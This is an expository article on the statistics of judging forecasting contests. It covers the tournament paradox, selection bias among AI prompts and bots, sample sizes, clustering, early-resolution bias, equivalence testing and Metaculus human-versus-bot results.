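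The losing-probability formula works here too, with p as the better-informed forecaster's probability. The less-informed forecaster would win about 29% of contests with 30 questions. Holzmann and Eulert proved the general result in *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014). If two forecasters both use their information perfectly, and one has all the other's information and more, that one has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. Real contests rarely fit these conditions. An AI system may have read more news than a professional forecaster but lack other information the forecaster has, and either may use what they have badly.

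A comparison is still possible without knowing any of the true probabilities. Lai and colleagues define the target as the difference in average closeness to the unknown probabilities on the questions asked. For the Brier score, this difference on one question is

(q₁ − p)² − (q₂ − p)² = q₁² − q₂² − 2p(q₁ − q₂).

The p² terms cancel, so p appears only multiplied by known numbers. Since the outcome X equals p on average, replacing p with X gives an estimate that is right on average. This estimate is the ordinary paired Brier difference. A score can therefore estimate which forecaster was closer to the true probabilities, but not how close either one was.

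In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) distinguish the claim that one forecaster is better on average from the claim that it is better every time. Rejecting the second claim shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is rarely surprising. Their method for testing the first claim needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, provided the scores are bounded. They used it to compare Las Vegas betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the evidence favoured Vegas.

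Almost any forecaster can come out ahead over a few games. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who gave the Washington Nationals a 60% to 80% chance in every game. The Nationals won four of the seven, though the Vegas odds made them underdogs in six. The fan's average Brier score is 0.274, better than the 0.295 for the Vegas odds and the 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight.

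The choice of proper scoring rule also affects how real forecasters rank. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm et al., 2015) compares forecasts of world events under a family of simple proper rules, each suited to decisions with a particular balance of costs and losses. In many pairs, each forecaster beat the other under some of the rules. Several forecasters each had the best score for some decisions, so the best forecaster depended on the decision.

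## Is the winner of a large contest usually the best forecaster?

The more people enter a contest, the more likely it is that a less accurate forecaster will win by luck. Over 100 questions with true probabilities of 0.5, a rival whose forecasts are all off by 0.1 beats a perfect forecaster about 16% of the time. With ten such rivals whose errors are independent, at least one beats the perfect forecaster about 80% of the time.

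### The prediction tournament paradox

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous kept the 100 questions from his two-person comparisons but entered 300 contestants. Their errors rose in equal steps from 0 to just under 0.3, so the most accurate contestant knew every true probability and the 100th was off by about 0.1. On each question, each contestant's forecast was too high or too low at random, independently of the others. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the few most accurate contestants never won.

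Den Rooijen (2026) reran this set-up in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Competing in a Prediction Tournament*, and counted how often particular contestants won.

| Contestant's error | Wins in 100,000 tournaments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 318 |
| 0.10 | 896 |
| 0.15 | 524 |
| 0.20 | 205 |
| 0.25 | 65 |
| 0.299 | 24 |

If every contestant had an equal chance, each would have won about 333 times. Interpolating between the rows gives the winner an average error of about 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the whole field, so the winner is, on average, only slightly more accurate than a contestant picked at random.

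Aldous attributes the result to the spread of the contestants' forecasts. The most accurate contestants give almost identical forecasts and get almost identical scores. Those with errors around 0.1 score a little worse on average, but their forecasts differ from one another, and there are so many of these contestants that a few will happen to have most of their errors in the direction of the actual outcomes. He compares the contestants to people shooting at 100 red targets while the judges measure the distance to hidden blue targets, each a random distance from a red one. The best shooters all hit near the red targets and score about the same, while some of the weaker shooters happen to miss towards the blue ones.

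In the simplest case, every true probability is 0.5, and a perfect forecaster's Brier scores over 100 questions total exactly 25. A contestant whose forecasts are each off by e expects a total of 25 + 100e². Their actual total is lower, and so better, when more of their forecasts are above 0.5 for events that happen and below 0.5 for events that don't. Aldous estimates that the winning total would be around 23.

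| Error | Expected total | Forecasts that must lean the right way to reach 23 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25.04 | more than 100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 25.25 | 73 | 0.0002% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 0.20 | 29 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 0.30 | 34 | 69 | 0.01% |

A contestant with an error of 0.02 can't reach a score of 23 even if all 100 forecasts lean toward the actual outcome. With an error between 0.10 and 0.20, a contestant needs no more than 65 such forecasts to reach it. About 100 of the 300 contestants have errors in that range.

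Aldous contrasts forecasting contests with sport, where a mistake usually hurts and only occasionally helps. If an event has a probability of 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 is as likely to score better than a forecast of 0.5 as it is to score worse. Its squared error is 0.09 lower if the event happens and 0.11 higher if it doesn't.

### How much depends on near-perfect forecasters

The paradox is strongest when some contestants are almost perfect. Aldous repeated the simulation with errors from 0.05 to 0.35, then from 0.10 to 0.40 and from 0.15 to 0.45. As the errors increased, the more accurate contestants began to win more often than the less accurate ones. But the very best still won less often than he thought most people would guess.

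The simplified version explains the change. Going from an error of 0 to 0.10 adds 1 point to the expected total, while going from 0.15 to 0.25 adds 4, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. In both cases the standard deviation of the total rises by 1 point. So when even the best contestants make sizeable errors, less accurate rivals have a much larger expected penalty for the same increase in luck. Aldous concludes that a win is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. Nobody observes those probabilities, so an organiser can't check directly which case applies.

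Other details of the model matter less. Another Delft thesis, van der Eng's *Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2025), found that tournaments were better at picking out accurate forecasters when the true probabilities were near 0 or 1 than when they were near 0.5. This fits the earlier formula, in which an error of a given size is easier to detect near the extremes. The scoring rule affected who won, and the log score was among the best, but no rule removed the paradox. When the size of a contestant's errors varied from question to question, Aldous found a stronger effect, while van der Eng found no difference.

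A third thesis, by de Vries (2026), *The randomness in prediction tournaments*, compared ways of choosing the winner. One method scores contestants against a reference forecast built from the other contestants' forecasts. It chose the most accurate contestant more often than two methods that rely partly on a lottery.

### When contestants share their errors

Aldous's simulated contestants err independently, and their forecasts scatter evenly around the true probabilities. He acknowledges that real forecasters tend to err in the same direction.

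At the opposite extreme, suppose all 300 contestants err in the same direction on each question, each by their own amount. Let s be +1 when they are all too high and −1 when they are all too low. Over N questions, a contestant with error e has a total Brier score that exceeds the perfect forecaster's by

N(e² − 2eM),

where M is the average of s(X − p) over the questions. This is lowest when e equals M. With Aldous's 100 questions, M averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 0.04. In half of the tournaments M is negative and the perfect forecaster wins. In the other half, the contestant whose error is closest to M wins, and M exceeds 0.08 in only about 2.5% of tournaments. The winner is then almost always among the 80 most accurate contestants, and half the time is the best of all.

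Aldous reached a similar conclusion for the case where everyone overestimates every probability. The most accurate contestant has a comparatively good chance of winning, because fewer events often happen than expected. He also simulated a field in which half the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. When events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, one of the most accurate contestants tended to win. When more or fewer happened, some contestants who were biased in that direction overtook the most accurate ones.

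In real contests, forecasters' errors are partly shared. AI forecasters' errors are probably correlated, so the paradox should be weaker among them than in Aldous's simulation. But shared information can also make a win less meaningful. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a hypothetical group of 20 equally skilled forecasters, in which 19 give identical forecasts and the other gives a very different one. If this happened throughout a contest, the odd one out would always finish first or last, and would win about half the time despite being no better than the others.

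### Do good human forecasters stay good?

If a high ranking were mostly luck, the leaders would fall back to the average in the next contest. MacKay won the York mathematics department's first football-forecasting tournament in 2010 using back-of-the-envelope estimates, and did much worse once others began using data from the sport's governing bodies. We can't tell from one person's results whether the drop was due to luck or stronger competition, but researchers have followed hundreds of forecasters over several seasons.

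Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence agency from 2011. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, and at the end the team invited the top 2% of forecasters to become superforecasters. Aldous notes that selecting people this way means assuming that a high finish mainly reflects ability, and suggests that this assumption deserves scrutiny.

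The superforecasters remained accurate for two years across hundreds of questions, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), although one would have expected them to fall back towards the average. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that they did fall back somewhat, but that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. However, the project had placed them in elite teams, which may have improved their forecasts.

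Correlations between individuals' scores on different questions are more informative. A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected several estimates of these correlations from earlier studies.

| Forecasters | Results compared | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
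| 515 people in the Good Judgment Project | Random halves of each person's questions | About 21 per half, on average | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project | Ranks in consecutive seasons | Over 100 per season | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| 326 volunteers in a later tournament | Two sets of questions | 94 per set | 0.36 |

The first correlation is surprisingly high for so few questions. Random halves cover the same period, so a person who was well informed or hard-working that year benefits in both. Some events may also have affected questions in both halves. Forecasters could also update their forecasts until each question closed. The correlation between halves was 0.83 for scores on people's last forecasts and 0.68 for scores on their first. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that this difference reflects stable differences in how much effort people put into updating. Such effort can't affect scores in a contest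 that allows only one forecast per question.

The correlations between seasons suggest a smaller lasting advantage. If scores were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, only about one in eight of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The original top 2% would still average about one standard deviation better than the mean in the second season. The 70% figure is much higher, probably because of the teams or because keeping the status did not require another top-2% finish.

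Skill can persist between rounds despite the paradox. In Aldous's tournament with 300 contestants, the variance formulas imply a correlation of about 0.7 between contestants' scores in two separate rounds of 100 questions, even though the most accurate contestant never wins either round. The scores distinguish people with errors of 0.05 from people with errors of 0.25 quite well, but they don't rank the leaders correctly. Choosing the top 2% as a group is therefore much safer than assuming the winner is the best.

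When a forecaster has a very short record, other information about them can help predict their accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence tests and similar measures were useful predictors of people's accuracy when little was known about their past performance. As results accumulated, past performance became the stronger predictor.

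### Picking the best of many versions

The same kind of luck affects a developer who tries several versions of an AI forecaster and keeps the one with the best score. Even if the versions are equally good, the best score will be better than their true average. When the scores are independent and roughly normal, the expected size of this bias depends on the number of versions:

| Versions tried | Expected bias of the best score, in standard errors |
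|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 300 | 2.88 |

Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts for the same model on 50 questions, each with a true probability of 0.5. Every forecast is too high or too low by 0.1, independently at random. Each prompt then has an expected Brier score of 0.260, with a standard error of 0.014. The best score among the 20 will average about 0.234, which is better than the 0.250 expected for a forecaster who knows all the true probabilities. The developer would see an improvement of about 0.026 over the typical prompt, due entirely to chance.

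In practice, some prompts are better than others, so choosing the one with the best score helps somewhat. If the prompts' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.005, the winner would look about 0.028 better than average but would be only about 0.003 better on new questions, a ninth of the apparent gain.

The bias is smaller when the versions' scores rise and fall together, because luck that affects every version equally can't influence the choice. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score among 20 equally good versions is biased by about 0.84 standard errors instead of 1.87. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, probably have correlated scores, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar forecasts. Trying 20 checkpoints may therefore produce little more bias than trying a handful of very different systems.

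Entering several bots in a contest has a similar effect. If 20 equally skilled bots compete and their scores are independent, a developer who owns five of them has a 25% chance of taking first place, compared with 5% for a developer who owns one. If the five gave identical forecasts, they would count as one entry, and the developer's chance would be about 6%. With five independent bots, a developer who reports only the best bot's score overstates that bot's accuracy by an average of 1.16 standard errors. A reader who sees only that score needs to know how many bots the developer entered.

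More questions reduce the problem, and the number needed grows slowly with the number of entrants. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on contest design, cites a proof that a contest with honest forecasters needs a number of questions proportional only to the logarithm of the number of entrants. The table above gives a sense of why, since most of the bias with 300 versions is already present with 20. Going from 20 to 300 raises the bias from 1.87 to 2.88 standard errors, and about 2.4 times as many questions would shrink the standard error enough to cancel the increase.

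Scoring the winner on new questions removes the bias. In the example with 20 equally good prompts, the developer would choose one using the first 50 questions and then score it on 50 new ones. The chosen prompt did well on the first set partly by luck. Luck on the new questions can't affect the choice, so the prompt's expected score on them is its true score of 0.260. The new score still has a standard error of 0.014, but it is as likely to be too high as too low.

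The developer can use the fresh set only once for this purpose, because testing the top five prompts on it and reporting the best would bring the bias back. The new questions must also depend on different events from the original ones. If both sets contain questions about the same ceasefire, a prompt whose forecasts happened to be too optimistic about it could benefit from the same luck in both sets.

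## How many resolved questions are enough?

Scoring a chosen system on new questions removes the bias, but the result means little if there are too few questions. The number needed depends on how small a difference the organiser wants to detect and how often they are willing to reach the wrong conclusion.

A test comparing two forecasters can be wrong in two ways. It can report a difference when the forecasters are equally accurate, and the chance of this is the significance level, which researchers usually set at 5%. It can also miss a real difference. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means the test will miss a difference of that size one time in five.

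A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee any particular level of statistical power. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) measured the power of five common rules for forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the outputs of the solar plants in a network. The rules generally failed to detect some basic forecasting errors.

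### The sample-size formula

Let D be the difference between two forecasters' expected scores per question, and s the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on the same question. Over n independent questions, the average observed difference has a standard error of s/√n.

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. The observed gap varies around D in roughly a bell curve. For it to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, D must lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So D must equal (1.96 + 0.84)s/√n. Writing z₁ for 1.96 and z₂ for 0.84, and solving for n, gives

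n = (z₁ + z₂)² s² / D².

With these conventional values, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Raising the power to 90% increases it to 10.5. Testing for a difference in only one direction (a one-sided test) reduces it to 6.18 at 80% power. In every case, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for language model tests in general. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 0.03 between two models' average scores takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

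Suppose every question has a true probability of 0.5, and a perfect forecaster competes against a rival who is off by e each time. The gap D is e², and the variance formula for paired differences gives s = e, so the number of questions needed is 7.85e²/e⁴, or 7.85/e². The table also shows how often the perfect forecaster would be significantly ahead in contests with fewer questions.

| Rival's error | 30 questions | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,500 questions | Questions for 80% power |
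|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19% | 52% | 98% | over 99.9% | 196 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 17% | 52% | 97% | 785 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 7% | 17% | 49% | 3,140 |

When every question has a true probability of 0.5, detecting an error of 0.1 in a rival's forecasts takes about 785 questions. If the rival answers every question with a 0 or a 1, the error is 0.5, and detecting it still takes about 31 questions. When the true probabilities are 0.9, detecting an error of 0.1 takes about 283 questions.

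The formula agrees with Bosse's simulations in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. It implies that detecting his noisiest forecaster with 80% power takes about 200 questions, and detecting the one with half as much noise takes about 790. Bosse thought asking each forecaster 500 questions separately was impractical. He wished platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold would share questions so that everyone's track records could grow.

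A significant result from a short contest also tends to exaggerate the gap. With an error of 0.1 and 100 questions, the true gap and the standard error are both 0.01. The perfect forecaster's observed lead is significant only if it exceeds 0.0196, which is nearly twice the true gap.

Comparing several systems takes even more questions. Five systems make ten pairs, and testing each pair at 5% gives ten chances of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction, which starts by testing the most significant pair at 0.5% instead of 5%. Detecting a given gap at that stricter level takes about 70% more questions.

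### Estimating the number for real forecasters

Nobody knows s before a contest, but it is roughly bounded by the forecasters' root-mean-square disagreement, as in MacKay's bound on luck. If two AI systems typically disagree by 0.1, about 785 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.01, and about 3,140 are enough to detect a gap of 0.005. With the same disagreement, the 3,000 questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.005.

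After a contest, the scores can be used to estimate how much luck affected the result. Bosse and colleagues resampled their 1,499 questions 10,000 times. GPT-5, with a Brier score of 0.149, beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini, with 0.155, in 99.1% of the resamples. That corresponds to a lead of about 2.4 standard errors. If the true gap is 0.006, a new set of 1,499 questions would show a significant difference only about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,100 questions.

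The same team tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecasts better when also given research and forecasts on three to five smaller, related questions. On 500 questions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the improvement held in 94.4% of resamples. The team calls this significant, but 94.4% corresponds to a lead of about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant on a two-sided 5% test. If the true improvement is 0.009, about 1,550 questions would give that test 80% power.

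FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* states that distinguishing a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. This is about right if the great forecaster is nearly perfect and the good one is off by 0.1, but 1,000 questions are too few if the good one is off by only 0.05.

Mistakes in resolving questions can further raise the number of questions needed. A human expert checked 100 of the team's automated resolutions and found two with the wrong yes-or-no answer. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, the true probability is 0.8, and we compare a forecaster who says 0.8 with one who says 0.7. The wrong answers hurt the more confident forecaster's score more, so the expected gap between their scores shrinks from 0.010 to 0.0076. The number of questions needed for 80% power rises from about 500 to about 910. If the second forecaster says 0.9 instead of 0.7,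 the same mistakes widen the gap.

### The Foresight Arena estimates

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply the formula to AI agents that try to beat the market price on Polymarket. They assume a one-sided 5% test, 80% power, true probabilities of 0.5, and an agent whose forecasts differ from the market's by 0.15. Then s is 0.15, and the number of predictions is 6.18 × 0.15²/D², or 0.139/D². Detecting an edge D of 0.02 in Brier score takes 348 predictions, or 50 rounds of their benchmark, which uses about seven markets per round. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392 predictions, or 199 rounds. A two-sided test would raise the required predictions to about 440 and 1,770.

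The paper also lists much smaller numbers for larger edges, such as 56 predictions for an edge of 0.05 and 14 for 0.10. These rows keep the disagreement at 0.15, which has an implausible consequence. Suppose the market is wrong by m, and the agent moves away from the market price by d in the right direction. The agent's own error is then m − d, so its edge is

m² − (m − d)² = 2md − d².

Solving for m gives (D + d²)/(2d). The third column of the table shows m for a disagreement of 0.15. The last column shows the number of predictions for an agent that is exactly right. Such an agent's disagreement equals the market's error, so the number is 6.18/D.

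| Edge over the market | Predictions, in the paper | Market error this requires | Predictions if the agent is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 0.09 | 1,237 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 0.11 | 618 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 0.14 | 309 |
| 0.03 | 155 | 0.18 | 206 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 0.24 | 124 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 0.41 | 62 |

An edge of 0.05 requires the market to be wrong by about 0.24 on average, and an edge of 0.10 requires about 0.41. In the second case, the market would price an event with a true probability of 0.5 at 0.09, and the agent would forecast 0.24. According to the paper, prices in busy markets are probably close to calibrated and edges over them are probably around 0.01 to 0.03, so the last two rows are a poor basis for planning a contest.

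The paper's leaderboard is simulated, although it labels the agents with the names of real models. Each agent made about 350 predictions. Three agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, so they had a real edge over the market. But their measured edges were only 0.003 to 0.005, with standard errors of about 0.0036, and none was significant. An agent that guessed at random was worse than the market by 0.139, which was clearly significant.

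Nechepurenko and Shuvalov conclude that detecting differences of 0.003 to 0.008 would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions. But their calculation assumes a disagreement of 0.15 between the simulated agents and the market, and the standard errors on the leaderboard imply that the actual disagreement was only about half as large. If the leading agent's true edge equals the 0.0049 it achieved, about 1,200 predictions would be enough to detect it, compared with about 5,800 under the paper's assumption.

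The paper's variance formula implies that doubling an agent's disagreement with the market price doubles the standard error, which contradicts the paper's suggestion that the standard error shrinks as disagreement grows. Larger disagreements make an edge easier to detect only if the edge grows faster than the standard error. This happens when the agent's probabilities are exactly right, because its edge then grows with the square of the disagreement.

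Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 20 rounds, or 140 predictions, before drawing conclusions about rankings. Under their assumptions, 140 predictions give 80% power to detect only edges above about 0.03.

### Questions that share a cause

All these numbers assume independent questions. Suppose instead that n questions fall into clusters of m, and that the paired score differences within a cluster have a correlation of r. Each difference then shares some of its luck with the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective number of questions is

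n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If 100 questions fall into clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 100/2.2, or about 45 independent questions. A comparison that would need 785 independent questions would need about 1,730 questions clustered this way.

Each additional question about the same event adds less information. With 20 events and a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the same event, 100 questions (five per event) are as informative as 45 independent ones, and 400 questions (20 per event) are as informative as 60. Adding more questions about those 20 events can never provide more information than 67 independent questions would.

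The relevant correlation is between score differences, and it can be low even when the outcomes are closely linked. As in the earlier example of grouped questions, it is high only when one forecaster's probabilities differ from the other's in the same direction throughout a cluster.

*AIA Forecaster* includes a benchmark built from 322 prediction-market questions. The developers asked each one as of five dates and counted the results as 1,610 questions. All five versions of a question share one outcome, so if the system's forecasts are always higher or always lower than its rival's, the differences between their scores are highly correlated across the five dates. With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 questions would provide about as much information as 380 independent ones.

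A single large cluster of related questions can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If the score differences on the 121 Gaza questions in Bosse and colleagues' set had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, and the other 1,378 questions were independent, the effective size of the 1,499-question set would be about 760.

The team checked for overlap by having GPT-5.2 rate random pairs of questions from the same topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as concerning completely different entities or events. But the outcomes of such questions can still share a cause. One question about Gaza was whether at least ten hostages would be released under an agreement, and another was how many aid trucks would be collected from the crossings. Both outcomes probably depended on the state of the ceasefire talks.

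The questions also cover a single period, from mid-October to the end of December 2025. The models' forecasts averaged between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. A model that gave lower probabilities would therefore have scored better on many questions at once. One quarter's results can't show how much of that advantage would remain in a quarter when more of the events happened.

Researchers can estimate the effect of clusters from the scores by calculating a clustered standard error. They subtract the overall average from each score difference and add up the results within each cluster. They then square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions. Miller found that the clustered standard error can be three times the ordinary one. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 1.34 points instead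 of 0.44, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend a similar correction when several markets concern the same election. The method is unreliable with only a few clusters, and researchers have to decide which questions belong in the same cluster.

Forecasts made one after another are less of a problem. Lai and colleagues proved that the distribution of the average score difference approaches a bell curve even if the forecasts and the true probabilities depend on earlier outcomes. This result suits daily rain forecasts, where each outcome is known before the next forecast, but not 20 questions about one ceasefire that an AI system answers on the same afternoon.

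### Questions that resolve early

Questions that resolve early are mostly yeses, which is a problem if organisers who need more questions score whatever has resolved so far. If a question asks whether something will happen by December 31, it can resolve yes at any time, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline.

Suppose an organiser collects forecasts on 200 questions on January 1, and each event has a 20% chance of happening by its deadline. Half the deadlines are at the end of June and half at the end of December. By the end of June, the first group has produced 20 yeses and 80 noes. In the second group, ten events have happened and the other 90 questions are open, so 27% of the 110 resolved questions are yeses. On those questions, a perfect forecaster who always says 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.204, and a rival who always says 0.3 has a better (lower) score of 0.199. Once all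 200 questions resolve, the perfect forecaster has the better score, 0.160 against 0.170.

More questions don't help, because this is a bias rather than random error. With 20,000 questions, the rival would almost certainly lead in June.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect by simulating a perfect forecaster on 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every date before the last deadline. The paper also examines 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions in data from August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 questions raised the observed frequency of yeses at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

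The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve early only as a no. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions used in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) had resolved early, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036.

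Lehmann proposes keeping a question only if its scheduled date has passed, even when the answer is already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* similarly recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. Metaculus makes a similar correction in its public track record. In the example above, the organiser would discard the ten early yeses and score the 100 June questions.

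Grouping questions by how long they actually took to resolve reintroduces the bias. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look miscalibrated within those groups. The dates of the forecasts can cause a similar problem. *AIA Forecaster* spaced its five forecast dates between a market's opening and its actual resolution, so a market that ended early contributed as many forecasts as one that ran to its deadline. The benchmark therefore contains too many forecasts from shortly before a surprise.

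Waiting for an answer is impractical when a question takes decades to resolve. Lehmann discusses the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which cover 30 years and so can't be fairly evaluated until 2038. Separate probabilities for each year would have allowed a fair score at any time. The organiser of an AI contest can likewise ask for the probability of an event by June as well as by December.

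Early scoring also affects what forecasters should report. If they know only early resolutions will count, they do best by reporting the probability of a yes among the questions that get scored, which is 27% in the example. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a case in which a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance does best by entering 100%.

### When a contest finds no difference

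A non-significant result doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. For example, over 100 questions with true probabilities of 0.5, a perfect forecaster has an 83% chance of failing to get significantly ahead of a rival with errors of 0.1.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, cites a live test of AIA Forecaster on 64 markets in August 2025. The developers said this was too few to distinguish the system from the market consensus. If the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, an observed gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 0.02 in either direction.

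Showing that two forecasters are about equal requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the scores, the researcher must choose a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. One one-sided test must then rule out that the first forecaster is worse by the margin or more, and another must rule out that it is better by the margin or more. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

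Suppose the margin is 0.01, the standard deviation of the score differences is 0.1, and the observed gap is 0.004. The conclusion depends on the number of questions:

| Questions | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.012 to 0.020 | −0.016 to 0.024 | no | no |
| 1,500 | 0.000 to 0.008 | −0.001 to 0.009 | no | yes |
| 4,000 | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.007 | yes | yes |

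With 100 questions, the contest hasn't settled anything. With 4,000, it shows that one forecaster is better, but by less than the margin.

If the forecasters are equal, a test of equivalence with 80% power needs about 8.6s²/M² questions, where s is the standard deviation and M is the margin. For a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about 860 questions for a margin of 0.01 and 3,400 for a margin of 0.005. If the true gap is half the margin, a margin of 0.01 needs about 2,500 questions. The test needs far fewer questions when the two forecasters give similar probabilities. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a margin of 0.01 needs about 77 questions if the forecasters are equal.

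A wide margin makes equivalence easier to show but less interesting. In Bosse and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5 by 0.015, so a margin of 0.02 could count the two as equivalent. Even a margin of 0.01 is as large as the expected penalty for being off by 0.1 on every question.

Someone deciding whether an AI system can replace human forecasters may only need to know that it isn't worse by more than the margin. That takes a single one-sided test and, if the two are equally accurate, about 620 questions instead of 860. Any of these tests should use clustered standard errors when questions share a cause. Otherwise the intervals will usually be too narrow, and the researcher may declare the forecasters equivalent on too little evidence.

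## What have contests between AI systems and human forecasters shown?

Early claims that AI systems match human forecasters relied on few questions. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of twelve language models and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts and a human crowd's on 31 questions. But the humans could have been much more accurate without the test detecting it. If the paired differences in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.1, a test with 31 questions would have 80% power only for average differences of 0.05 or more, which is the expected penalty for giving probabilities that are off by 22 percentage points on every question.

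Most later claims came from backtests. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that large live contests had not reliably reproduced those results, and that professional forecasters had led by a wide margin in all four contests Metaculus had analysed. Live results published since are much closer.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots in six seasons. It chooses the professionals for their accuracy on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 scored questions, which Metaculus had drawn at random from the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of the three days, without access to the professionals' forecasts.

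Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best total scores on questions the professionals did not answer, then tested them on the 99 shared questions. This avoids the bias of choosing the top bots and scoring them on the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The table shows the bots' average head-to-head score in each season. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better.

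| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 5.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 5.4 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 3.2 |

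The summer interval can be calculated from the p-value. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so the gap of 0.26 was about 0.08 standard errors, and the standard error was about 3.2. The report's p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring implies nearly the same standard error.

The head-to-head score is a difference of logarithms, so it can be converted into a ratio of probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability that was, on a geometric average, 22% higher than the bots' probability. The difference was 1.3% in spring 2026 and 0.3% in summer.

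The 2025 contest had more than enough questions to show that the professionals were better than the bots at that time. The head-to-head scores that quarter had a standard deviation of about 42 points per question, so detecting a true gap of 20 points with 80% power would take only about 35 questions. The contest had 93, and Metaculus calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.00001.

### How large was the improvement?

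The first four seasons show no trend. The scores got worse in 2025, but Metaculus pointed out that the true score could have been −15 throughout. The precision-weighted average of the four results is −14.9, with a standard error of 2.5, and luck alone would often make the results vary this much around it.

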